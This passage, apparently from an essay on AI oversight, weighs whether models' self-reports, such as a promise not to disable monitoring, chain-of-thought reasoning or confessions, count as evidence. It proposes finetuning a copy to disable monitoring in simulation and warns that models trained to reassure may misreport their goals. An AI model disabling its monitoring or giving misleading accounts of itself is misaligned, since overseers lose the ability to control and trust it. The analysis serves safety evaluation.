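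A developer could apply the same test to a promise such as "I would not disable my monitoring". It would finetune a copy of the model to disable monitoring in a simulation, with no self-descriptions in the training data, and then ask the copy whether it would disable its monitoring. If the copy still said that it would not, the original's promise would be worthless as evidence. If the copy said that it would, the original's answer would deserve more weight, though a newly trained habit might be easier for a model to report than one that arose by itself. Li and colleagues say that people must always check self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

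Finally, the developer must not have trained the model on the reports it offers as evidence. This is harder than leaving a few questions out of the training data, because a model that has learned to say reassuring things about its honesty will probably say them about its goals too. Outsiders can't verify this condition unless the developer discloses how it trained the model to talk about itself. OpenAI's statement about pressure on Astra's reasoning is a useful disclosure, but it covers only the chain of thought, and readers have to trust that it is accurate.

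Written reasoning on hard tasks comes closest to meeting these conditions, since researchers can measure how often monitors miss something and can check the reasoning by changing the prompt. A model's assurance that it would behave well in a situation nobody can stage does not meet the first condition, because its error rate is unknown. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its findings show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. The alternatives it names in the system card include monitoring activations and having models confess. A confession is also a self-report, so its absence would be reassuring only if the developer knew how often a model that has misbehaved confesses.
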